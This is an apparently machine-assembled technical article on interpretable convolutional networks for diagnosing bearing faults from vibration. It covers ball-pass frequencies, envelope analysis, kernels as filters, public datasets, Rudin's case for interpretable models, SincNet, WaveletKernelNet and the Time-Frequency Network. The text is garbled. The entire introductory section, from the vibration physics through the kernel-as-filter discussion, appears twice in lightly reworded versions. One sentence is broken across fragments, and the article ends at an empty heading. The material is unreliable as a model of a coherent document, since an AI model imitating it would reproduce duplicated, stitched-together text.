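# Interpretable convolutional networks for machine fault diagnosis: built-in designs and post hoc explanation compared

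## How vibration reveals a fault and how a convolutional network reads it

Machine fault diagnosis means identifying which part of a machine has begun to fail, normally from sensor readings taken while the machine runs. The usual sensor is an accelerometer, which sits on the housing and records vibration. Nearly three quarters of predictive-maintenance methods use vibration data, according to *Data-driven machinery fault diagnosis* (Neupane, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025). Most research concerns the rolling element bearing, which supports a shaft on a ring of balls or rollers between an inner and an outer race. These bearings are involved in about 40 to 90 per cent of machine failures, depending on the size of the machine, according to figures quoted in *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015).

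Engineers long diagnosed machine faults by hand, computing spectra of vibration signals and searching them for the frequencies that particular defects produce. A convolutional neural network can now classify the raw signals directly, often with near-perfect test accuracy, but it outputs a fault label without an explanation. To provide one, some researchers constrain the network before training so that part of it has a physical meaning, while others train an ordinary network and explain its decisions afterwards. Judging either approach requires some knowledge of how a fault changes the signal and what a network can learn from it.

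### Impacts, ringing and the two frequencies

Suppose a small pit has formed in the outer race. Every ball that rolls over it delivers a short blow, and the blow sets the surrounding metal ringing at its natural frequencies, often thousands of hertz. The ringing dies away, the next ball arrives, and the metal rings again. Li and colleagues simulate such a fault with a formula that, written in continuous time, is

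$$x(t)=\sum_r e^{-\beta (t-r/f_m-\tau_r)}\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f_c\,(t-r/f_m-\tau_r)\big)$$

where each term is zero until its own impact. In their example the impacts repeat at *f_m* = 110 Hz, the structure rings at *f_c* = 3,900 Hz, and the decay rate β is 900 per second. The small random shift τ stands for slip, since real balls do not roll perfectly. With these numbers each ring fades to about a third of its height in 1.1 milliseconds, after roughly four oscillations, and has practically vanished when the next impact comes 9.1 milliseconds after the last.

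The ringing frequency *f_c* is the carrier frequency, and the repetition rate *f_m* is the modulation frequency. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms for faults in rotating machinery generally. The carrier frequency depends on the structure and the sensor's position. The modulation frequency depends on the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed, so it identifies the damaged part.

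Its value follows from simple kinematics. Take *n* balls of diameter *d*, their centres on a circle of diameter *D*, touching the races at contact angle φ. The outer race stands still and the inner race turns with the shaft *f_r* times a second. If the balls roll without slipping, the cage that holds them turns at *f_r*/2 · (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos φ), a little under half the shaft rate. During one turn of the cage, *n* balls pass any fixed point on the outer race. The inner race overtakes the cage at the difference between their speeds, and *n* balls pass a point on it for each turn gained. Hence the ball-pass frequencies of the outer race (BPFO) and the inner race (BPFI), which *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025) lists in this form:

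$$\mathrm{BPFO}=\frac{n}{2}f_r\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)\qquad \mathrm{BPFI}=\frac{n}{2}f_r\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

When the outer-race and inner-race frequencies are added, the terms in *d*/*D* cancel, so the sum is always *n* times the shaft rate. For the bearing in the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) recordings, which much of this literature relies on, Li and colleagues give multiples of 3.585 for the outer race and 5.415 for the inner race. At 30 turns a second, the outer race therefore produces 107.55 impacts a second and the inner race 162.45. These add up to 270, nine times the shaft rate, as expected for a bearing with nine balls. The figure of 30 is rounded, and CWRU's *Bearing Data Center* lists speeds that fall from 1,797 to 1,720 revolutions per minute as the load rises, which lowers the outer-race frequency from about 107.4 to 102.8 Hz.

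An engineer rarely finds a peak at 107.55 Hz in the spectrum of the recording itself, because stronger vibration from shafts and gears fills the low frequencies. The fault stands out better at higher frequencies, near the carrier, but there it appears as a cluster of peaks spaced *f_m* apart. Envelope analysis recovers this spacing. The engineer uses a filter to isolate a band around a resonance, traces the band's slowly varying amplitude (the envelope), and takes the spectrum of that trace. The modulation frequencies appear directly in this envelope spectrum.

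*Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics of Local Faults in Rolling Element Bearings*, an application note by Konstantin-Hansen for the instrument maker Brüel & Kjær, uses a synthetic signal to show how much envelope analysis can recover. He generated pulses at 40 Hz whose strength rose and fell four times a second, then added much stronger noise below 1 kHz. The pulses could not be seen in the raw signal, but the envelope of a narrow band around 11.6 kHz had a spectrum with clear peaks at 40 Hz and its multiples, each with smaller peaks 4 Hz to either side.

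Those side peaks can also help locate the fault. A pit in the inner race rotates with the shaft, moving in and out of the zone where the load is greatest, so its impacts strengthen and weaken once per turn. Konstantin-Hansen found this signature on a ship's propeller shaft turning 2.95 times a second. He used a resonance near 2.6 kHz as the carrier, and the envelope spectrum had peaks at multiples of 35.19 Hz with side peaks 2.95 Hz away. Inspection of the replaced bearing confirmed an inner-race fault.

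### A kernel is a filter

A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, the kernel, along the signal. At each position it multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them and adds up the products. For a kernel of *K* weights *w* and a constant *b*, the output at sample *t* is

$$y[t]=b+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}w[k]\,x[t+k]$$

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. *A Multi-size Kernel based Adaptive Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2022) explains that this weight sharing limits overfitting by keeping the number of parameters small. The paper calls the layers before the classifier the "filtering stage", and the first of them is literally a filter.

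In signal processing, a finite impulse response filter computes a weighted sum of the latest *K* samples, $\sum_k h[k]\,x[t-k]$. Write the kernel's weights in reverse order, *h*[*k*] = *w*[*K*−1−*k*], and the two sums agree except for a delay of *K*−1 samples and the constant *b*. The name describes what happens to a single spike: the filter puts out its *K* weights one after another and then nothing. A Fourier transform of the weights gives the kernel's frequency response,

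$$H(f)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}h[k]\,e^{-2\pi i f k/f_s}$$

with *f_s* the number of samples per second. Where |*H*(*f*)| is large, the kernel passes vibration at that frequency, and where it is small the kernel suppresses it. Anyone can therefore take a trained first layer, transform its weights and see which bands it lets through.

A kernel of *K* weights can separate frequencies only if they are at least about *f_s*/*K* apart, where *f_s* is the sampling rate, so a shorter kernel is a less selective filter. At 12,000 samples a second, 100 weights give a resolution of about 120 Hz, which is enough to pick out a resonance band. Three weights give a resolution of 4,000 Hz in a spectrum 6,000 Hz wide, so they can do little more than favour one broad region of the spectrum over another.

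This reading fully applies only to the first layer. A kernel in the second layer is also a filter, but its input has already passed through a nonlinear step, so its frequency response no longer corresponds to frequencies in the machine's vibration.

### From raw window to class probabilities

A recording lasts seconds or minutes, and the network classifies it in short stretches called windows. *Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification Under Variable Conditions* is a convenient example because all of its network's layer sizes are published.

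## How vibration reveals a fault and how a convolutional network reads it

Machine fault diagnosis identifies which part of a machine has begun to fail, normally from sensor readings taken while the machine runs. The usual sensor is an accelerometer, mounted on the housing to record vibration. Neupane, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) report in *Data-driven machinery fault diagnosis* that nearly three quarters of predictive-maintenance methods use vibration data. Most research concerns the rolling element bearing, which supports a shaft on a ring of balls or rollers between an inner and an outer race. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2015), in *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method*, cite estimates that such bearings are involved in 40 to 90 per cent of machine failures, depending on the size of the machine.

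Engineers long diagnosed machine faults by hand, computing the spectra of vibration signals and searching them for the frequencies that particular defects produce. A convolutional neural network can now classify the raw signals directly, often with near-perfect test accuracy, but it outputs a fault label without an explanation. To address this, some researchers constrain the network before training so that part of it has a physical meaning, while others train an ordinary network and explain its decisions afterwards. Judging either approach requires some knowledge of how a fault changes the signal and what a network can extract from it.

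### Impacts, ringing and the two frequencies

Suppose a small pit has formed in the outer race. Every ball that rolls over it delivers a short blow, and the blow sets the surrounding metal ringing at its natural frequencies, often thousands of hertz. The ringing dies away, the next ball arrives, and the metal rings again. Li and colleagues simulate such a fault with a formula that, in continuous time, is

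$$x(t)=\sum_r e^{-\beta (t-r/f_m-\tau_r)}\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f_c\,(t-r/f_m-\tau_r)\big)$$

where each term is zero until its own impact. In their example the impacts repeat at *f_m* = 110 Hz, the structure rings at *f_c* = 3,900 Hz, and the decay rate β is 900 per second. The small random shift τ stands for slip, since real balls do not roll perfectly. With these numbers each ring fades to about a third of its height in 1.1 milliseconds, after roughly four oscillations, and has practically vanished when the next impact comes, some 9 milliseconds after the last.

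The ringing frequency *f_c* is the carrier frequency, and the repetition rate *f_m* is the modulation frequency. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to faults in rotating machinery generally. The carrier frequency depends on the structure and the sensor's position. The modulation frequency depends on the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed, so it identifies the damaged part.

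Its value follows from simple kinematics. Take *n* balls of diameter *d*, their centres on a circle of diameter *D*, touching the races at contact angle φ. The outer race stands still and the inner race turns with the shaft, *f_r* times a second. If the balls roll without slipping, the cage that holds them turns at *f_r*/2 · (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos φ), a little under half the shaft rate. During one turn of the cage, *n* balls pass any fixed point on the outer race. The inner race overtakes the cage, and *n* balls pass a point on it for each turn it gains. Hence the ball-pass frequencies of the outer race (BPFO) and the inner race (BPFI), which *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025) lists in this form:

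$$\mathrm{BPFO}=\frac{n}{2}f_r\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)\qquad \mathrm{BPFI}=\frac{n}{2}f_r\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

The outer-race and inner-race frequencies always add up to *n* times the shaft rate, because the terms in *d*/*D* cancel. For the bearing in the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) recordings, which much of this literature uses, Li and colleagues give the two frequencies as 3.585 and 5.415 times the shaft rate. At 30 turns a second, an outer-race defect then produces 107.55 impacts a second and an inner-race defect 162.45. These add up to 270, nine times the shaft rate, because the bearing has nine balls. The shaft rate of 30 is rounded; CWRU's *Bearing Data Center* gives speeds from 1,797 down to 1,720 revolutions per minute across the range of loads, which lowers the outer-race frequency from about 107.4 to 102.8 Hz.

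An engineer rarely finds a peak at 107.55 Hz in the spectrum of the raw recording because shafts and gears produce stronger vibration at low frequencies. The fault stands out better at higher frequencies, near the carrier, but there it appears as a cluster of peaks spaced *f_m* apart. Envelope analysis recovers this spacing. The engineer filters the signal to keep only a band around a resonance, traces the slowly varying amplitude of the filtered signal (the envelope), and takes the spectrum of the envelope. Modulation frequencies appear directly in this envelope spectrum.

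Konstantin-Hansen's application note for the instrument maker Brüel & Kjær, *Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics of Local Faults in Rolling Element Bearings*, uses a synthetic signal to show that the method can recover pulses hidden by noise. The signal combined 40 Hz pulses, whose strength rose and fell four times a second, with far more powerful noise below 1 kHz. The raw trace showed no recognisable pulses, but the envelope of a narrow band around 11.6 kHz had a spectrum with clear peaks at 40 Hz and its multiples, each with smaller peaks 4 Hz to either side.

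Those side peaks can indicate a fault in the inner race. A pit there rotates with the shaft, moving in and out of the zone of highest load, so its impacts strengthen and weaken once per turn. Konstantin-Hansen found this signature on a ship's propeller shaft turning 2.95 times a second. He used a resonance near 2.6 kHz as the carrier and obtained an envelope spectrum with peaks at multiples of 35.19 Hz and side peaks 2.95 Hz away. Inspection after the bearing was replaced confirmed an inner-race fault.

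### A kernel is a filter

A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, the kernel, along the signal. At each position it multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them and adds up the products. For a kernel of *K* weights *w* and a constant *b*, the output at sample *t* is

$$y[t]=b+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}w[k]\,x[t+k]$$

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, which keeps the number of parameters small and so limits overfitting. *A Multi-size Kernel based Adaptive Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2022) calls the layers before the classifier the "filtering stage", and the first of these layers does literally filter the input signal.

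In signal processing, a finite impulse response filter computes a weighted sum of the latest *K* samples, $\sum_k h[k]\,x[t-k]$. Write the kernel's weights in reverse order, *h*[*k*] = *w*[*K*−1−*k*], and the two sums agree except for a delay of *K*−1 samples and the constant *b*. The name describes what happens to a single spike: the filter puts out its *K* weights one after another and then nothing. A Fourier transform of the weights gives the kernel's frequency response,

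$$H(f)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}h[k]\,e^{-2\pi i f k/f_s}$$

with *f_s* the number of samples per second. Where |*H*(*f*)| is large, the kernel passes vibration at that frequency, and where it is small the kernel suppresses it. Anyone can therefore take a trained first layer, transform its weights and see which bands it lets through.

A kernel of *K* weights can only separate frequencies that are at least about *f_s*/*K* apart, where *f_s* is the sampling rate. At 12,000 samples a second, a 100-weight kernel has a resolution of about 120 Hz, which is fine enough to pick out a resonance band. A three-weight kernel has a resolution of about 4,000 Hz in a spectrum 6,000 Hz wide, so it can do little more than favour one broad region of the spectrum over another.

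A kernel's frequency response applies directly to the machine's vibration only in the first layer. Second-layer kernels are also filters, but their input has already passed through a nonlinear step, which mixes and shifts the original frequencies.

### From raw window to class probabilities

A recording lasts seconds or minutes, and the network classifies it in short stretches called windows. *Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification Under Variable Conditions* (2025) describes a network that takes windows of 10,000 points. Its first layer has 32 kernels of three weights each, which turn one signal into 32 filtered copies of 9,998 points. Max-pooling then keeps the larger of each pair of neighbouring values, which halves the length to 4,999. A second layer applies 64 kernels, each spanning three positions in all 32 copies, and another pooling step leaves 64 sequences of 2,498 values. Laid end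 to end, these make 159,872 numbers. The last layer outputs three scores, for a healthy bearing, an inner fault and an outer fault.

The softmax function turns the scores *z* into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, *p_c* = exp(*z_c*) / Σ exp(*z_j*). Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct class on labelled windows. Nothing in this procedure refers to races, balls or resonances, so the network can learn any pattern that separates the labels.

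*Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) uses much wider kernels, with 64 kernels of 100 weights in the first layer and 32 of 50 weights in the second. Each layer's output passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and is then pooled over four values. According to the paper, a shorter kernel would miss slow changes in amplitude. The kernel lengths only partly support this reason. At 12,000 samples a second, 100 samples last 8.3 milliseconds, less than the 9.3 milliseconds between two outer-race impacts on the CWRU bearing, so a single first-layer kernel can match the ringing after an impact but not the interval between impacts. A second-layer kernel works on pooled values and therefore covers about 300 original samples, or 25 milliseconds, which is long enough to include two or three impacts.

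Filtering a signal, discarding its negative half and keeping local peaks roughly extracts its envelope. An ordinary network with suitable weights could therefore do a rough envelope analysis, though training does not guarantee this. Some designers prefer to do this step themselves. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) feeds its network an envelope spectrum with frequencies expressed as multiples of the shaft rate. In *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026), one branch slides its kernels along 512 points of the ordinary spectrum, where resonance bands and sidebands form recognisable shapes. These kernels match shapes in the spectrum, so their Fourier transforms do not show which vibration frequencies they pass.

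### What fits in a window

*Real-Time Vibration-Based Bearing Fault Diagnosis Under Time-Varying Speed Conditions* (2023) favors short windows because they yield more training samples from a recording and the motor's speed changes less within each one. It uses windows of 2,000 points at 20,000 samples a second. But shorter windows give coarser frequency resolution, because a spectrum cannot separate frequencies closer together than about one divided by the window's duration. The table shows this limit for several window sizes, with impacts counted at 107.55 a second.

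| Points | Samples per second | Duration | Outer-race impacts | Finest frequency step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48,000 | 21 ms | 2.3 | 46.9 Hz |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 100 ms | 10.8 | 10 Hz |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 167 ms | 17.9 | 6 Hz |
| 32,768 | 12,000 | 2.7 s | 294 | 0.37 Hz |

The last row gives the record length that Li and colleagues chose for a conventional search of the spectrum. Konstantin-Hansen advises a frequency step five to ten times finer than the difference one wants to detect. The inner- and outer-race frequencies are 54.9 Hz apart, so by his rule separating them takes a record of roughly 90 to 180 milliseconds. The 167-millisecond window is within that range, but the 21-millisecond window is much too short. It is also shorter than one turn of the shaft, which takes 33 milliseconds, so it cannot contain a full cycle of the once-per-turn rise and fall of an inner-race fault.

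Finer distinctions need much longer recordings. Konstantin-Hansen tested a worn-out bearing whose envelope spectrum had peaks close to both ball-pass frequencies. With a frequency step of 0.032 Hz, which takes about half a minute of recording, he could see that the peaks were 1 Hz away from those frequencies, at half-multiples of the shaft rate. The bearing was loose, and neither race had a local fault.

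By contrast, a 21-millisecond window is long enough for about 80 cycles of a 3,900 Hz carrier, and even a frequency step of 47 Hz locates the carrier to within about one per cent. Short windows therefore favour reading the carrier over the modulation frequency, but do not rule out the latter. Two impacts are enough to measure one gap, and a gap of 9.3 milliseconds is clearly different from the inner race's 6.2. But slip and noise blur a single gap, which makes it weak evidence, while every ring in the window carries the resonance. A network that relies on the resonance may have learned a property of the test rig, because moving the sensor or altering the machine changes the measured resonance.

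### The public recordings

The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) test rig uses a two-horsepower motor. According to the university's *Apparatus & Procedures*, the experimenters used electrical discharges to burn single pits 0.007 to 0.040 inches across into the test bearings. They recorded vibration at 12,000 samples a second, and also at 48,000 for drive-end faults. In *Enhancing Reliability Through Interpretability*, a survey of the field, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe the dataset as a modest test because many models score nearly perfectly on the signals recorded at the lower rate, which makes the models hard to rank.

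The survey covers five other collections. Paderborn University's covers 32 bearings: six healthy, twelve damaged artificially and fourteen worn out in accelerated life tests. The IMS and XJTU-SY sets follow bearings until they fail, and Southeast University's also covers gears. The MFPT set has baseline, inner-race and outer-race recordings. Its healthy baseline was sampled at twice the rate of its faulty recordings, so unless someone resamples them, a network could separate healthy from faulty without using the fault.

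Cutting recordings into overlapping windows can also leak training data into the test set. If windows of 10,000 points start every 5,000 points, each shares half its samples with the next, and a random split puts neighbouring windows in both the training and test data. *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023) warns that this general kind of leakage inflates reported accuracy.

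### Two schools and four terms

A network has built-in interpretability, also called ante hoc or intrinsic interpretability, when design constraints imposed before training give part of it a known meaning. The standard example is a first layer whose kernels must all be wavelets, which are short oscillations of a prescribed shape. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interpretable design, which concerns the model itself, from explanation, which concerns the model's output.

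Post hoc methods explain a trained network's decision without changing the network. The explanation is usually an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it affected the output. Grad-CAM and SHAP are the best-known methods.

Explanations of either kind can be judged by their faithfulness and their plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how closely it matches what an engineer expects. For example, a network might tell outer-race from inner-race faults by a slight difference in carrier frequency. An explanation that cites 107.55 Hz would then be plausible to a bearing specialist but unfaithful. One that cites 3,900 Hz would be faithful but look odd, and the specialist could learn from it that the network might fail on another machine.

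Post hoc explanation came from computer vision, where class activation mapping appeared in 2016. Some fault researchers turned vibration signals into time-frequency images so that they could apply the vision tools unchanged. Built-in designs drew on signal processing, using physically meaningful kernels or turning the steps of a known algorithm into layers. Chen and colleagues surveyed publications from 2017 to March 2024 and found 175 post hoc papers and just over 30 built-in ones. Sixty papers on interpretable fault diagnosis had appeared by the end of 2021, and another 129 followed in the next two years.

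The ratio of 175 to 30 needs some care because the survey's post hoc search terms included attention mechanisms, components that weight parts of the input and are built in before training. The *CS-SHAP* paper classifies an attention-based network as ante hoc. Cummins and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on predictive maintenance and found post hoc methods only slightly ahead overall and interpretable designs ahead in fault diagnosis. Post hoc explanation may well be more common, since its tools are ready-made and fit any network, but its lead depends heavily on what the reviewers searched for and how they classified attention.

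## The case for building meaning into the first layer

An ordinary convolutional network starts training with random kernels, and an engineer must later work out what they do from the weights. In a constrained network, the designer chooses the form of the kernels before training. If every kernel in the first layer is a band-pass filter with an adjustable centre frequency, training can move the band but cannot change the type of filter, and an engineer can read the centre frequency from the trained parameters.

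Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, argued for building meaning into the first layer of networks that process vibration signals. In their account, an ordinary first layer tends to learn noisy kernels that pass several unrelated frequency bands, especially when training samples are few. Such kernels evidently help the network classify but represent mechanical signals poorly. The researchers chose the first layer because it processes the full raw signal and because, in a deep network, gradients can fade before reaching it during training.

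### Rudin's general argument

The best-known general argument for building models this way comes from outside fault diagnosis. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that a separate explanation of a black box cannot match it everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases misdescribes the other 10 per cent.

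Even an explanation that matches all of a model's outputs can reach them from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

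This reasoning is strongest against explanations that are themselves models built to imitate the original. An attribution does not imitate the network, so the step about discarding the original does not apply to it directly. Rudin instead objected that attribution maps show which parts of an input a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

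Rudin's alternative is a model "constrained in model form", so that it obeys something people know about the subject, such as a physical law. Cummins and colleagues separate two ways of doing this: making a model simple enough to follow, or tying its computations to real-world quantities, as a wavelet layer does. Rudin also described a spectrum from models a person can follow completely to models with only a light constraint. A deep network with a constrained first layer belongs near the lightly constrained end. In such a network, her claim that interpretable models supply their own faithful explanations applies only to the first layer.

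Rudin also called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and a readable model helped her team find errors in the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) narrows the claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For these problems, many different models do about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Image recognition is not noisy in this sense, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and she grants that very complex networks dominate there.

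Bearing diagnosis on a test rig is more like recognizing a chair. The experimenters know which damaged bearing they fitted, and near-perfect test scores suggest that a signal window almost determines its label. Rudin's reason for expecting no loss of accuracy therefore applies poorly here, and only experiments can show how much accuracy, if any, is lost. Her argument about faithfulness does not depend on noise. She also concedes that constrained models take more expertise and effort to build. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), from the post hoc side, raises the related objection that constraining an architecture limits its flexibility and scalability.

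### SincNet: two cut-off frequencies per kernel

The design that fault researchers adapted came from speech processing. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, built a network that identifies speakers from raw audio and made every kernel in its first layer a band-pass filter. An ideal filter of this kind passes everything between a lower frequency *f*₁ and an upper frequency *f*₂ and blocks the rest. It equals a filter that passes everything below *f*₂ minus one that passes everything below *f*₁, and an inverse Fourier transform turns that difference into kernel weights:

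$$g[n]=2f_2\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_2 n)-2f_1\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_1 n),\qquad \mathrm{sinc}(x)=\frac{\sin x}{x}$$

Here *n* is the offset in samples from the middle of the kernel, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are in cycles per sample. A kernel that passes 3,400 to 4,400 Hz in a signal sampled 12,000 times a second has *f*₁ = 0.283 and *f*₂ = 0.367.

The ideal filter would need infinitely many weights. Truncating it makes its response ripple inside the band and leak outside it, so Ravanelli and Bengio multiply the weights by a Hamming window, a smooth curve that tapers towards both ends. Training adjusts only each filter's two cut-off frequencies, not its gain, because later layers can scale the filter's output.

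A layer of 80 kernels, each 100 weights long, has 8,000 learnable parameters in an ordinary network and 160 in SincNet. A kernel needs length to be selective, and doubling that length doubles the parameter count in the ordinary network but leaves SincNet's unchanged.

Ravanelli and Bengio added up the responses of all the filters in the layer to see which frequencies it responds to most strongly. The sum for SincNet had three clear peaks: one in the range of vocal pitch, one near 500 Hz and one between 900 and 1,400 Hz, where resonances of the vocal tract help distinguish vowels and voices. The ordinary network also responded more strongly to low frequencies, but without distinct peaks at the resonances.

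For *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (2018), the same two researchers ran a more telling test, in which they knew what the filters should learn. They added strong noise between 2.0 and 2.5 kHz to the recordings and trained both networks to recognise speech. If a network had learned to ignore the noisy band, its filters should respond weakly there. SincNet's filters did so after training on an hour of speech. The ordinary network's filters did not yet, but they did by the end of training.

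That result only partly supports building meaning into the first layer. It shows that a first layer's summed response can reveal what the layer has learned, and that a constrained layer reveals it sooner, but the ordinary layer turned out to be readable too. The constraint also guarantees that each kernel has a single band with known edges, which a free kernel may or may not have.

### WaveletKernelNet: a scale and a shift

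A SincNet kernel treats all frequencies in its band alike and assumes nothing about how the signal behaves over time. A bearing fault produces short bursts of ringing, so Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the first layer's kernels with wavelets. They start from one fixed shape, the mother wavelet ψ, and make each kernel by stretching and moving it:

$$\psi_{u,s}(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\,\psi\!\left(\frac{t-u}{s}\right)$$

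The scale *s* stretches the wavelet, the shift *u* moves it along the time axis, and the factor 1/√*s* keeps its energy constant. Training adjusts only *s* and *u* in each kernel.

Their worked example is the Morlet wavelet, a cosine inside a bell-shaped envelope. With *v* = (*t* − *u*)/*s* for short, and *C* a constant, its real part gives the kernel

$$\psi_{u,s}(t)=\frac{C}{\sqrt{s}}\,e^{-v^2/2}\cos(5v)$$

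The cosine completes a cycle whenever 5*t*/*s* grows by 2π, so with *t* counted in samples the kernel centres on

$$f_c=\frac{5f_s}{2\pi s}$$

At 12,000 samples a second, a scale *s* of 2.8 puts the centre frequency at about 3.4 kHz. Training would have to lower *s* to about 2.45 to reach the 3,900 Hz resonance of the simulated fault described earlier. The response of the kernel centred at 3.4 kHz falls to half its peak about 800 Hz to either side, so it passes roughly 2.6 to 4.2 kHz. The scale also sets this width, which is a fixed fraction of the centre frequency, so training cannot narrow the band without also moving it down.

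Training works as in any network, except that the correction has to pass through the formula. An ordinary layer changes each of its 16 weights separately. Here the software works out how the classification loss *H* would change with each weight, multiplies that by how the weight would change with *s*, and adds up the results over the kernel:

$$s\leftarrow s-\eta\sum_t\frac{\partial H}{\partial \psi_{u,s}(t)}\,\frac{\partial \psi_{u,s}(t)}{\partial s}$$

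The learning rate η sets the step size, and the update rule for *u* has the same form. All 16 weights change together, and the kernel remains a Morlet wavelet throughout.

The scale derivative in the paper contains a misprint, so it is worth deriving again. Since *v* = (*t* − *u*)/*s*, a change in *s* changes *v* at the rate −*v*/*s*. The product and chain rules then give

$$\frac{\partial \psi_{u,s}}{\partial s}=\frac{C}{s^{3/2}}\,e^{-v^2/2}\left[-\tfrac12\cos 5v+v^2\cos 5v+5v\sin 5v\right]$$

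The first term in the brackets comes from the factor 1/√*s*, which reduces the wavelet's amplitude as it widens. The second comes from the widening envelope, and the third from the slower oscillation. The published version has the cube root of *s* in the denominator of the first term instead of *s*^{3/2}, which makes the term more than three times too large at a scale of 2.8. This error may not have affected the experiments, because deep-learning software normally computes such derivatives from the kernel formula.

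The shift has much less effect than the scale. A convolutional layer already slides its kernel to every position in the window, so moving the wavelet by *u* samples produces the same output *u* samples earlier or later. The move multiplies the frequency response *H*(*f*) by a factor of magnitude one, so the kernel passes the same frequencies at the same strength. A large shift pushes part of the wavelet off the end of a 16-weight kernel, changing its shape, and different delays in different channels can affect how the second layer combines those channels. Both effects are small, and neither gives the shift a meaning that an engineer could use.

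A learned shift can be informative in a different kind of layer. Ámon, Fenech and colleagues (2025), in *Rational Gaussian wavelets and corresponding model driven neural networks*, classify heartbeats with a layer that outputs a few wavelet coefficients, each at a learned time and scale, instead of sliding its wavelets along the signal. The time parameter therefore identifies a moment in the signal. A window cut from a bearing recording at an arbitrary point has no such special moment. Ámon and colleagues describe WaveletKernelNet as "partially interpretable", which is fair.

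A known formula also makes a kernel readable only if the kernel is long enough to contain the wavelet. Sixteen samples are enough for the 3.4 kHz wavelet at 12,000 samples a second, because its envelope has almost vanished at both ends. But Li, Zhao and colleagues recorded their own bearings at 96,000 samples a second. If *t* again counts samples, a centre of 3.4 kHz at that rate requires a scale of about 22, and a 16-weight kernel then holds little more than half an oscillation. The weights are only a fragment of the intended wavelet, so the frequency calculated from *s* no longer describes what the filter passes.

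Choosing a mother wavelet means making an assumption about the signal a fault produces. Li, Zhao and colleagues tried the Morlet wavelet, the Mexican-hat wavelet and the Laplace wavelet, which starts abruptly and then dies away, like metal ringing after a blow. The Laplace version classified best on all three of their machines, and kernels made from plain sine functions usually did worst. They attribute this to how well the kernels match the signal, since a convolution measures how closely the two resemble each other and the Laplace wavelet resembles an impact. The outputs for a sample signal only partly support this explanation. The Laplace kernels marked the impacts most clearly, but the outputs of the ordinary and sine kernels also concentrated there, while those of the Morlet and Mexican-hat kernels were more spread out.

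### The Time-Frequency Network: removing the phase

The output of a real-valued wavelet kernel rises and falls with the vibration itself, even when the vibration's strength is constant. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TFN*, wanted a first layer that reports strength alone. Their Time-Frequency Network gives each channel a pair of kernels with the same envelope, one containing a cosine and the other a sine. These are the real and imaginary parts of a single complex kernel. The layer applies both to the signal *x* and combines the results into a modulus:

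$$h=\sqrt{(\psi_{\mathrm{real}}*x)^2+(\psi_{\mathrm{imag}}*x)^2}$$

Their derivation of the difference is short. Take the stretch of signal under the kernel, of duration *T*, and split it into sine waves. Only the component at the kernel's own frequency ω survives the multiplication and summing, since the others average out to zero. Write that component as *a* sin(ω*t* + φ), with the phase φ measured from the kernel's current position. The cosine kernel then gives

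$$\int_0^T a\sin(\omega t+\varphi)\cos\omega t\,dt=\frac{T}{2}\,a\sin\varphi$$

and the sine kernel gives (*T*/2) *a* cos φ. A real kernel on its own therefore mixes the amplitude *a* with the phase. Squaring both outputs, adding them and taking the root leaves (*T*/2) *a*, because sin²φ + cos²φ = 1.

A steady 3,900 Hz vibration of amplitude one, sampled 12,000 times a second, advances in phase by 117 degrees from one sample to the next. With the factor *T*/2 left out and a starting phase of zero, the real kernel outputs 0, 0.89, −0.81 and −0.16 at successive positions, while the modulus stays at 1.

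The modulus of a band-pass filter's output is the envelope of that band. TFN's first layer therefore performs the first two steps of envelope analysis, isolating a band and tracing its amplitude, with the bands learned during training. The backbone performs the third step, finding the repeating pattern in the envelope.

### Three kernels compared

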